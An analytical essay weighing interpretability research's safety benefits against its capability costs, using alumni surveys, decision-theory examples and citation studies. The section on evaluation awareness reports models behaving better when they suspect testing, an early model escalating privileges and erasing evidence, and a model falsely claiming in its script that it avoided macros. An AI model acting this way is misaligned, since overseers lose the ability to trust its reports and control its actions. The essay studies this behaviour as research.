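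Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the best-known argument about opportunity cost in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training course, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie taught at training camps himself and regretted steering too many students towards the field.

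He called interpretability a "honeypot" that is very good at attracting technical people who would be better off doing something else, unless they had an unusual talent for it. He preferred alternatives such as technical work for AI regulation, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, research on adversarial attacks, and outreach. One reader replied that he had mostly just asserted that these were more valuable. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the whole method, arguing that big scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand.

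Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but neither shows that the next student should choose interpretability. Ngo's point also applies to other new kinds of safety research and supports having some people in each. Segerie similarly wanted a more diverse field, with some people in interpretability.

MATS came to share part of the concern. In its winter 2023–24 programme, 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce that dominance. It had about 60 scholars and estimated that the field had roughly 500 technical researchers, so it recognised that its choice of mentors could shift the whole field. Training also takes mentors' time, and for 95% of mentors, taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

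The honeypot can still be good for safety on balance if it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Suppose ten students take up interpretability, and only seven of them would otherwise have worked on safety. The ten do more for safety than those seven would have done on other safety topics if an interpretability researcher contributes more than 70% as much as another safety researcher. If the students later move on to other safety topics, as Segerie would like, the only loss is the time they spent on interpretability.

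### What alumni surveys found

The most detailed survey covers the first four MATS programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. In 2024, 72 alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working on AI alignment or control (keeping a system safe even if its goals are bad), 29% were doing independent alignment research, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied too late for the main results. Of the three, two mentioned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, at Anthropic. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve safety, which the term "capabilities" does not usually cover.

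Adding the two late answers cuts the ratio of alumni in alignment jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs from 35:1 to about 12:1. MATS reasonably objects to adding only those two, since other alumni also answered late. But around 85 alumni did not answer in time, and people who left safety may be less keen to fill in a form from a safety programme. If a tenth of those 85 worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

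Later figures suggest that the share going into capabilities work is higher than 1.4%. In a 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS wrote that the programme's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. Someone else examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That estimate was quick and partly subjective, and some of the fellowships trained people for policy or journalism.

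MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It had some 446 alumni by January 2026, so perhaps a quarter to a third of them replied. In a table from an unsigned analysis of the survey, about 81% of the 106 respondents with an identifiable cohort were at a "frontier lab" and 95% were at an AI safety organisation. These categories must overlap, and the accompanying text gives lower figures for safety organisations. The table doesn't separate safety jobs at frontier labs from capabilities jobs, so it doesn't show how many people moved into capabilities work.

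All these surveys cover AI safety trainees in general. Interpretability researchers might leave for capabilities work more often than average, because they learn how leading models work inside, or less often, because Anthropic and Goodfire will pay them to stay in the field. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme thought 41% of the 56 scholars they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year, which means many trainees had an alternative to a capabilities job.

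### An example with the alumni figures

To calculate T, we also need to know what careers people would have had without the training. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 scholars what they would most likely have done that winter without it. About 24% said alignment research without a mentor, 13% alignment research with one, 21% a job outside alignment at a technology company, and 13% classes.

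Suppose 100 trained people have the same mix of careers as in the 2024 survey, with 78 in safety, one in capabilities and 21 elsewhere. A year of work by one safety researcher counts as +1, and work elsewhere counts as zero. In 2023 MATS guessed that adding one of its median scholars to safety would offset adding five to ten median capabilities researchers. The less favourable figure is five, so a year of capabilities work counts as −0.2. Together, the 100 people produce about 78 units of value a year. The table subtracts what they would have produced otherwise, under four different assumptions.

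| What the 100 would have done otherwise | Value of that work | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| All in capabilities research | −20 | +98 |
| All outside AI | 0 | +78 |
| The scholars' own answers | +33 | +45 |
| 78 in other safety work that is 25% more useful | +97.5 | −20 |

The calculation based on the scholars' own answers treats all the technology jobs as capabilities research and gives unmentored alignment research full value. The last row quantifies Segerie's worry. The careers after training are the same in every row, so we can't tell from the alumni survey alone whether the effect is positive.

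Even the +45 is uncertain. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey. If none of the others worked in safety or capabilities, the 100 people would produce 36 rather than 78, and the effect would fall to about +3. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the people who didn't answer. The data on what scholars would otherwise have done also come from a later group and cover only one winter. Someone who would have taken a software job that winter might still have entered safety research a year later. An organisation that runs introductory AI safety courses found that 105 of its alumni had moved into the field since taking part, but 85 of them had already wanted to when they applied. For those 85, the course may only have brought the move forward by some months.

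At MATS's exchange rate, the number of people who leave for capabilities hardly matters. With one person in capabilities for every eight in safety, the total value falls by less than the value of two safety researchers. But MATS's guess was about median capabilities researchers, and someone who joins a pretraining team at a leading company is probably not a median researcher. If each such person did as much harm as eight safety researchers did good, the harm would cancel everything the 78 achieved. The commenter from MATS now thinks that one new safety researcher offsets closer to 100 median capabilities researchers, so the departures would matter even less. The guess has changed at least tenfold in three years, so neither figure is very reliable.

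To use these results in the formula, we would have to convert them to percentage points. If a year's work by all of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 points, 45 more of them would lower it by about 0.0075 points a year. Over ten years they would lower it by 0.075 points, more than the 0.05-point safety gain of the invented projects. The effect through people is therefore too large to leave out, even though we can't be sure of its sign.

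### Why a better ratio is not enough

Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* offered a simpler defence. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the trainees went into capabilities.

The absolute numbers matter too. If the 500 would not otherwise have worked on capabilities, and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, capabilities research becomes 5% faster. Advanced AI that was ten years away then arrives almost six months sooner. If each lost month adds 0.2 points of risk, the total increase is about 1.1 points. The 50% increase in safety researchers would have to reduce risk by more than that to be good on balance.

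The companies might have filled the 500 jobs anyway. *AI safety undervalues founders* mentions an influential 2022 memo, which argued against recruiting large numbers of people into AI safety because they would dilute the field. The leading AI companies still grew two- to threefold a year afterward. Their growth makes it less likely that a few extra trainees changed how many people work on capabilities, but it also means more job offers for interpretability researchers.

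### Founders and late arrivals

An average can miss the few people who have the largest effects. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to get people working on existential risk. The commenter thought that if those companies count, such efforts have probably done strong net harm so far. The post's author, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, replied that the same efforts also created the movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She argued that without them the world would be facing those risks more blindly, and doubted that it would have gained much useful time. She has a stake in the answer, since her employer gave over $150 million for this kind of work in 2025, but it would be inconsistent to count the companies and leave out the movement.

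Training programmes can also produce founders. Hobbhahn attended MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A respondent to the 2024 survey told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. One organisation like that could outweigh several people who left for capabilities, but one successful AI company started by an alumnus could outweigh many more who went into safety. A survey with 72 answers can easily miss both kinds of founder.

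Training new people also takes time. One commenter on the 2026 post guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. That commenter would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. The post's author, however, had seen many people do useful work within a year of becoming involved. If the commenter is right, new interpretability researchers will add little to either safety or capabilities. The moves that matter would then be those of people who are already skilled, such as an engineer who leaves pretraining for interpretability, or an interpretability researcher who moves to pretraining.

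## What interpretability reveals about how hard alignment is

Interpretability research can reduce risk without training anyone or fixing any model, if its findings change what companies or governments do. Suppose researchers look inside a new model and find that it is deceptive, so the company decides not to release it. The model is as dangerous as before, but the company has avoided the harm of releasing it. The term I in the formula represents this effect of evidence on decisions. Decision theorists measure it by the value of information, which is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. If the company would have made the same choice whatever the researchers found, the value is zero.

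### Three scenarios that can look alike

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe:

- Optimistic: existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption.
- Intermediate: a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
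- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system much more capable than people are, so nobody should build one.

The right policy depends on the scenario. In the intermediate scenario, Anthropic would look for safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI from being developed.

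The pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A model with good values will pass hard safety tests, but so will a deceptive model that acts as if it has them. If both kinds are equally likely to pass, we can't use a pass to tell which kind we have. Anthropic thought that distinguishing them was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

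Amodei extended this argument in 2025. He wrote that because models are opaque, researchers can't catch one "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, and that testing a model for deceit from the outside is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both reactions and thought this might be why the debate had become so polarised.

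Better evidence would probably narrow the disagreement but might not end it, because much of the dispute is about systems that nobody has built yet. Proof that a current model is honest would not show that a far more capable successor will be honest too.

### When a test helps and when it does harm

In an example with invented numbers, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Proceeding with an advanced system loses 40 units if alignment is hard and nothing if it is easy. Delaying always loses 10, perhaps because a less careful competitor gains ground. Without more evidence, proceeding has an expected loss of 20, so delaying is better.

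Now suppose interpretability researchers develop a test that is right 80% of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy. Half of the results will be good news. After good news there is still a 20% chance that alignment is hard, so proceeding has an expected loss of 8, compared with 10 for delaying. After bad news it is better to delay. The average of these two losses is 9, so the test is worth 1 unit.

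| Accuracy of the test | Chance that alignment is hard after good news | Expected loss from proceeding on good news | Best response to good news | Expected loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 12 | Delay | 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 8 | Proceed | 9 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | Proceed | 5 |

A test that is right 70% of the time shouldn't change the decision, because delaying is better even after good news. But if people trust the test and proceed on good news, they lose 12 half of the time and 10 the other half, so their expected loss rises to 11. They would have been better off without the research. With these numbers, a test has to be right more than 75% of the time before anyone should act on it.

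People can also misuse the better test. Suppose a company that gets a bad result from the 80% test commissions a second, independent test of the same quality, and proceeds if that result is good. If alignment is hard, the chance of at least one good result is 36% instead of 20%. The expected loss is then 10.6, which makes the test harmful.

The harm from a poor test depends on what people would have done without it. A company under commercial pressure might proceed with no test, for an expected loss of 20. If it follows the 70% test instead, its expected loss falls by 9, to 11. Following the same test raises a cautious company's expected loss by 1.

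If we measure I in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe, it is +1 for the 80% test and −1 for the 70% test that people trust too much. Both effects are twenty times the size of the 0.05-point safety gain from the earlier hypothetical projects. Few projects could settle such a large decision alone, but even a small influence on it could outweigh a project's direct effects.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

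The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier is the best-documented case of internal evidence changing how aligned a model appears. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test with 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give a model an opportunity to do something unethical and apparently get away with it. Sonnet 4.5 never took the opportunity, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test.

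To find out whether recognising the test was affecting the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers chose fourteen patterns in its internal activity that might represent being tested. Ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They derived the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activity for "The following is a real scenario" from the activity for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then suppressed one pattern at a time while the model responded.

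| Test | Responses that mentioned being tested | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions with a pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

For most of the patterns, suppression led to harmful actions on the honeypots at rates of 1–5% or zero. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with equal strength, and the model took no harmful actions. This makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention being tested. With a testing pattern suppressed, it deleted them, which suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested may have influenced its original refusal.

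The 8–9% figure is the highest of fourteen results, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical pattern. Suppressing a pattern may also have damaged the model's reasoning, as Anthropic acknowledges. The researchers also measured the features without intervening, in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, and found that they only weakly predicted harmful actions.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It also noted that Sonnet 4.5 still looked better than the earlier Sonnet 4, which had taken harmful actions on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests with nothing suppressed. The result does not prove that Sonnet 4.5 was scheming, because recognising a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles. In separate simulated audits, suppressing the patterns mostly made the model comply with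 harmful instructions, and did not make it pursue harmful goals of its own.

So we learn little from the experiment about whether alignment is hard, but a good deal about how far to trust a test score. Suppose the company in the worked example thinks its behavioural tests are 80% accurate, and interpretability shows that they are only 70% accurate. The company should now delay even after a good test result. The research has therefore cut its expected loss from 11 to 10, although nobody has learned whether alignment is hard.

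### Suspicions that a model did not write down

Sonnet 4.5 usually said so when it recognised a test, but a model could also recognise one without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) looks for this using a method that translates internal activity into English. One copy of the model describes a pattern of activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

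The Anthropic team applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 on sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. On ten of the sixteen evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its written output. In one blackmail scenario, it declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

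Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, rose when they strengthened a pattern associated with testing, and fell when they suppressed that pattern. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it, though several of those differences were within noise.

The team based the 5% threshold on ordinary coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%. With such a small sample, the true background rate could be as high as about 14%, so a score just above 5% may mean nothing. The team also warns that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. There is fairly good evidence that silent recognition occurs, but poor evidence of how often it does.

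As a result, the team planned to include these checks in future pre-release audits, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) now describes the method as commonly used in such audits. In one of the paper's examples, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of the model's internal activity characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

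In another case, Anthropic's researchers told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. Anyone reading the script could see that the line was false, but the internal descriptions also referred to misleading the grader, which is a possible motive.

### When looking inside makes a problem less worrying

Internal evidence can also make alignment look easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception about what the tool had returned. The internal evidence suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only when it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy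 and had not planned to deceive anyone.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was focusing heavily on the user's supposed native language long before it answered. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. Developers can fix a problem like that by correcting the data. The finding is more convincing than most because the team could confirm it without relying on the interpretability method.

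### Would testing behaviour have shown the same?

Much of the evidence about Sonnet 4.5 was visible without looking inside the model. The model wrote that it was being tested, and Apollo Research, which also tested it, said it could not rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI and Apollo had found a similar result in models' written reasoning. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), removing the models' awareness of being tested reliably increased misbehaviour in that work too.

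A purely behavioural argument also pointed towards the reassuring half of Anthropic's conclusion. A commentator in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* thought test awareness was not the main cause of the model's better scores, because some tests were indistinguishable from situations it could meet in real use. The same discussion includes the caution that a scheming model's best strategy is usually to misbehave only very rarely.

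For Sonnet 4.5, interpretability mainly added an estimate of the effect's size and some evidence that the model suspected a test without saying so. The Opus 4.6 findings depend more on internal evidence, since that model often wrote nothing about tests. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation might work as well. They prefer their method because a model might realize it was an evaluation only when asked, and because a deceptive model might lie.

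Experiments with planted behaviours support that distinction. *Pando* (2026) compares methods on models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model questions worked at least as well as any method that used its internals, but some internal methods became useful when the explanations were missing or false. In *AuditBench* (2026), auditors found hidden behaviours most often with tools that only query the model, while internal tools helped on some models and made little difference on others.

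Internal tools can also mislead an auditor. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models. All three internal tools helped it find racial biases, but one made it worse at finding age biases. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives a more favourable example, in which an internal method often indicated substantial bias where an ordinary test showed little.

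Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a model trained to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors given the English descriptions could discover this without the model's training data. But when they could search the initial training data, which described the biases, searching worked well and the descriptions gave no further benefit. An outside auditor who can't see a company's training data therefore has more to gain from tools that examine a model's internals than the company does.

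All of these experiments except the study with steering vectors used flaws that researchers had created. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. We expect internal evidence to matter most for models that are good at hiding what they are doing, but researchers have the least experience with such models.

### What a clean result is worth

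Researchers could confirm the faulty translations by looking at the data, regardless of how many other problems their method would have missed. But when they find nothing, their confidence that no problem exists should depend on how often the method misses problems.

Suppose a tool never raises a false alarm, and alignment is again equally likely to be hard or easy. If the tool misses a tenth of the hard cases, a clean result lowers the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 9%. If it misses half of them, the chance falls only to 33%, and if it misses nine-tenths, the chance falls only to 47%. Given the losses in the worked example, a clean result justifies proceeding only if the tool misses less than a third of the hard cases. Nobody knows how often the tools would miss natural deception in an advanced model, because there is no collection of confirmed cases to test them on.

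Interpretability has missed things on easier problems. On the blackmail evaluation, the English descriptions revealed less awareness of being tested than the model's written output did. This was partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions at tokens next to the model's written suspicions often gave no sign of them. In the experiment with the planted flaw, descriptions of activity just before the middle of the network mentioned the model's hidden motivation, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not, so an auditor who looked only there would have missed it.

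Reconstructions from the English descriptions captured 60–80% of the variation in internal activity, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares the original pattern with the rebuilt one and doesn't measure whether the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions from a similar method picked out the right pattern from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying what the patterns represented. A description can therefore identify a pattern without explaining what it represents.

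Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model is reading, such as a quotation that isn't there. They recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. These errors matter for public debate as well as for audits, because a plain-English sentence that seems to express a model's private thoughts is likely to persuade people far more than a graph, whether it is true or invented. False alarms do harm too, since delaying loses 10 in the example even when alignment is easy.

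A clean result can go out of date even if it was correct. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps learning after release, its earlier evaluation describes a version that is no longer running. The same is true of an examination of the model's internals, because the mechanisms can change along with the weights.

### Do decision-makers act on the evidence?

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the internal findings. The company judged it "very likely" to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, called for more realistic tests, and recommended making internal audits a standard part of pre-release safety evaluation. Releasing the model may have been the right decision, since it still compared well with its predecessors. But the company was judging a product it wanted to sell, using experiments that outsiders could not repeat without access to the model's internals.

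People made clearer decisions based on what models wrote. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the blogger Willison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment for the same reason. In both cases people stopped relying on a test, which protects against false reassurance, but neither decision by itself delayed a model.

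Doubts about testing have continued with later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour and treated the finding as a trend to watch.

Governments would have more trouble using evidence from inside a model, because few officials can judge whether it is relevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether audit reports written for policymakers rely on internal evidence from a different case. A report that did so could look thorough but give no information about the system being audited.

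Whether false reassurance makes I negative depends on who receives it. If a company was going to release its model anyway, believing a flawed clean result changes little, and an alarming result from the same tool might still make it stop. False reassurance does more harm when a government was about to require a delay, because it could persuade the government to let the company proceed.

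## What data exist, and why there are so few

Nobody has measured by how many months interpretability research speeds up AI progress, or how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Researchers have studied which papers other people cite, which changes reduced the compute needed to train language models, and what specialists believe. These results narrow some of the guesses in the formula but don't replace any of them.

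### Citations and influence

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how interpretability influences other research. It starts with the papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), and adds every paper that these cited or that cited them, forming a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier labelled the added papers by topic. In two checks, it was right 78% and 88% of the time about whether a paper belonged to "interpretability and analysis".

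Most citations to interpretability research come from outside the field, and a random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper. Mosbach and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of 456 outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over a third of them proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability findings probably don't drive the most influential research, even though its authors cite them.

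Their definition of the field inflates the figures because it covers any attempt to understand the behaviour or inner workings of language systems. One of their examples of influence is a set of tests for stereotypes, which can be run without looking inside a network. On the other hand, the starting set leaves out the big machine learning conferences, the forums and Anthropic's website, where much mechanistic interpretability research appears, including the induction-head paper.

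A citation shows that someone knew of a finding and thought it worth mentioning, but not that the finding made a difference. Suppose 100 papers on new methods cite an interpretability result. In 50 of them, the researchers added the citation afterwards to explain why the method worked. In another 40, the researchers would have had the same idea within a few months anyway. The result mattered to only the remaining ten, and we can't identify those ten from the citation network. The count can also be too low, because an engineer who reads a paper and changes a company's training run leaves no citation.

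Mosbach and colleagues came closer to the counterfactual question in a survey of 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most thought that without interpretability research, progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. But someone could give that answer whether they thought the delay would have been a week or two years.

People who worked on interpretability rated its impact lower than the others did. Since they had more reason to exaggerate it, this is mild evidence that outsiders overrate the field. But Mosbach and colleagues point out that insiders may have been judging the average paper while outsiders were thinking of the famous ones. If a few findings account for most of the impact, the outsiders could be closer to the truth.

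Of the five research areas in the survey, engineering large language models matters most for capabilities, but respondents ranked it last for the importance of interpretability. About 31% thought interpretability was not important for it. But 41% of respondents were PhD students, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so people who train commercial models were probably a small part of the sample.

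Orgad and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which counts interpretability research as useful only if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The counterfactual shares measure something close to this. They give examples of successes but no count, and say the successes are a small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to "actionable" interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

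A full count of such decisions would still mix safety gains with capability gains. Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability will speed up the design of new architectures by ruling out bad options. They list this as a benefit, but Payor and others on the forums would list it as the main drawback. To use the count, someone would have to sort the decisions into those that made models safer and those that made them more capable, and many would belong in both groups.

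### Which innovations made models more efficient

Another approach is to work backwards from progress in capabilities to its causes. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, people usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in computing power doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity growth similarly. The estimate of algorithmic progress is a total that doesn't show who or what produced it.

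Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In a later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break down that reduction. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

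They then trained old and new designs at several sizes to see whether the advantage of the new ones grew. For most changes it didn't, but it did for the transformer over the LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers mostly used before it. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and added a calculation for Chinchilla's rule on dividing computation between a bigger model and more data. Because the gains multiply, the last column of the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

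| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Neither of the two big changes came from interpretability. The transformer came out of research on machine translation, and DeepMind found Chinchilla's rule by training hundreds of models of different sizes. The smaller changes don't look like products of interpretability either. For example, Noam Shazeer, who introduced a component called SwiGLU in 2020, credited its success to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation of why it worked.

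The estimate leaves a factor of 6.5 in the 3,360-fold gain unexplained. That factor could come from better data, many small tricks or errors in the method, and it could include a contribution from interpretability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the result suggestive but notes that it relies on "heroically extrapolating" from tiny models across five orders of magnitude. The estimate also covers only the initial training on text, and only up to 2023, so we can't use it to judge what interpretability has contributed since.

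The list of 36 innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more useful for checking where ideas came from. It covers the techniques that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, cited for initial training. Nine spread training over many chips, eight change the architecture, and the rest include optimisers, number formats and methods for filtering text. None of the 36 comes from a paper whose main purpose was interpretability.

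Two of these methods have some connection with interpretability. The paper on LLM.int8(), a way to run models with less precise numbers, looked inside large models to learn why earlier attempts had failed, and found a few internal dimensions with unusually large values. The paper on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, reported that the method helped small models form induction heads. Interpretability offered a way to explain that gain, but was probably not the source of the idea for the method.

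If the 36 innovations were random draws from all innovations in leading models, finding none would be consistent with a true share of up to about 8%. They are not random draws, since Barnett had to leave out closed models and everything that happens after initial training. He also didn't trace the earlier research behind each innovation, where most of interpretability's influence would be. For a model built on H3, his method would have listed H3 but not the induction-head paper.

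Patel and Han (2026) attribute more of the progress to data in a newer study, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

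If they are right about data, participants in the forum debate may have worried too much about architectures. Some interpretability methods estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model. Orgad and colleagues mention a robotics project that used such a method to remove demonstrations that hurt performance, and matched or beat the best previous results with a third of the original data. No one has publicly reported an equally large gain for a leading language model, but a company that achieved one would have little reason to announce it.

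Even a well-measured gain in efficiency is hard to convert into months of acceleration, because estimates of the pace of software progress vary so widely. The earlier figure of two and a half months for Hyena's 20% saving assumed that other improvements halve the computation needed every eight months. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that estimates of software progress, including their margins of error, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The saving is worth more than two years at the slowest rate and two weeks at the fastest. At the newsletter's best guess of tenfold a year, it is worth about five weeks, and across its 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, between three weeks and four months.

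The answer also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. So there may be no single rate of progress to divide by.

### What specialists believe

The best-known survey about whether safety-motivated research does net harm concerned a different kind of research. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), planned to pay for better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring advanced AI closer but to do more good than harm, and wanted to know whether other informed people would rather stop it. She wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for years, and 30 of them replied:

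- 11 were positive and 14 leaned positive
- 4 had no idea
- 1 leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative"

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour. But Cotra chose whom to ask, the replies were not anonymous, and she had a lot of influence over grants in the field. One reader argued that an independent party should have run the survey. She also told respondents to ignore whether the money could do more good elsewhere, which funders need to consider.

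The 25 positive answers should not be applied to interpretability, because measurements of capabilities can convince governments that AI is dangerous without anyone understanding how the systems work, and they rarely suggest a new architecture. Only one respondent to Cotra's survey, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, directly addressed interpretability, and he did so without being asked. He guessed that generic interpretability research was cost-effective, or at least net positive, but said he felt very uncertain, and less sure than he was about Cotra's project.

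AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. They generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities, and they wrongly expected their colleagues to be stricter about this. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability research.

This is evidence that few alignment researchers accept the strict rule against capability externalities, but not that they think the externalities are small. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so a person who thought half of interpretability was harmful could also have disagreed with the statement. AE Studio suspects that researchers consider their own effect on capabilities negligible because the rest of the field is moving so fast. That may be right, but the survey had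 no question about it. The sample was also young, and most respondents had been in the field for less than two years.

Interviews with safety researchers in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) produced a similar ranking, with mechanistic interpretability among the directions they were most excited about. Their excitement mostly reflects how large they think S, the safety gain, is. No published survey seems to cover whether specialists think interpretability does more good than harm, let alone how much they expect it to accelerate capabilities.

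### Why the numbers are missing

Companies keep much of what they know private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides progress into growth in computation, techniques shared by all developers, and techniques private to one company. For the smallest models able to reach a given test score, shared and private techniques contributed about equally. A study of public papers could therefore miss about half the efficiency gains.

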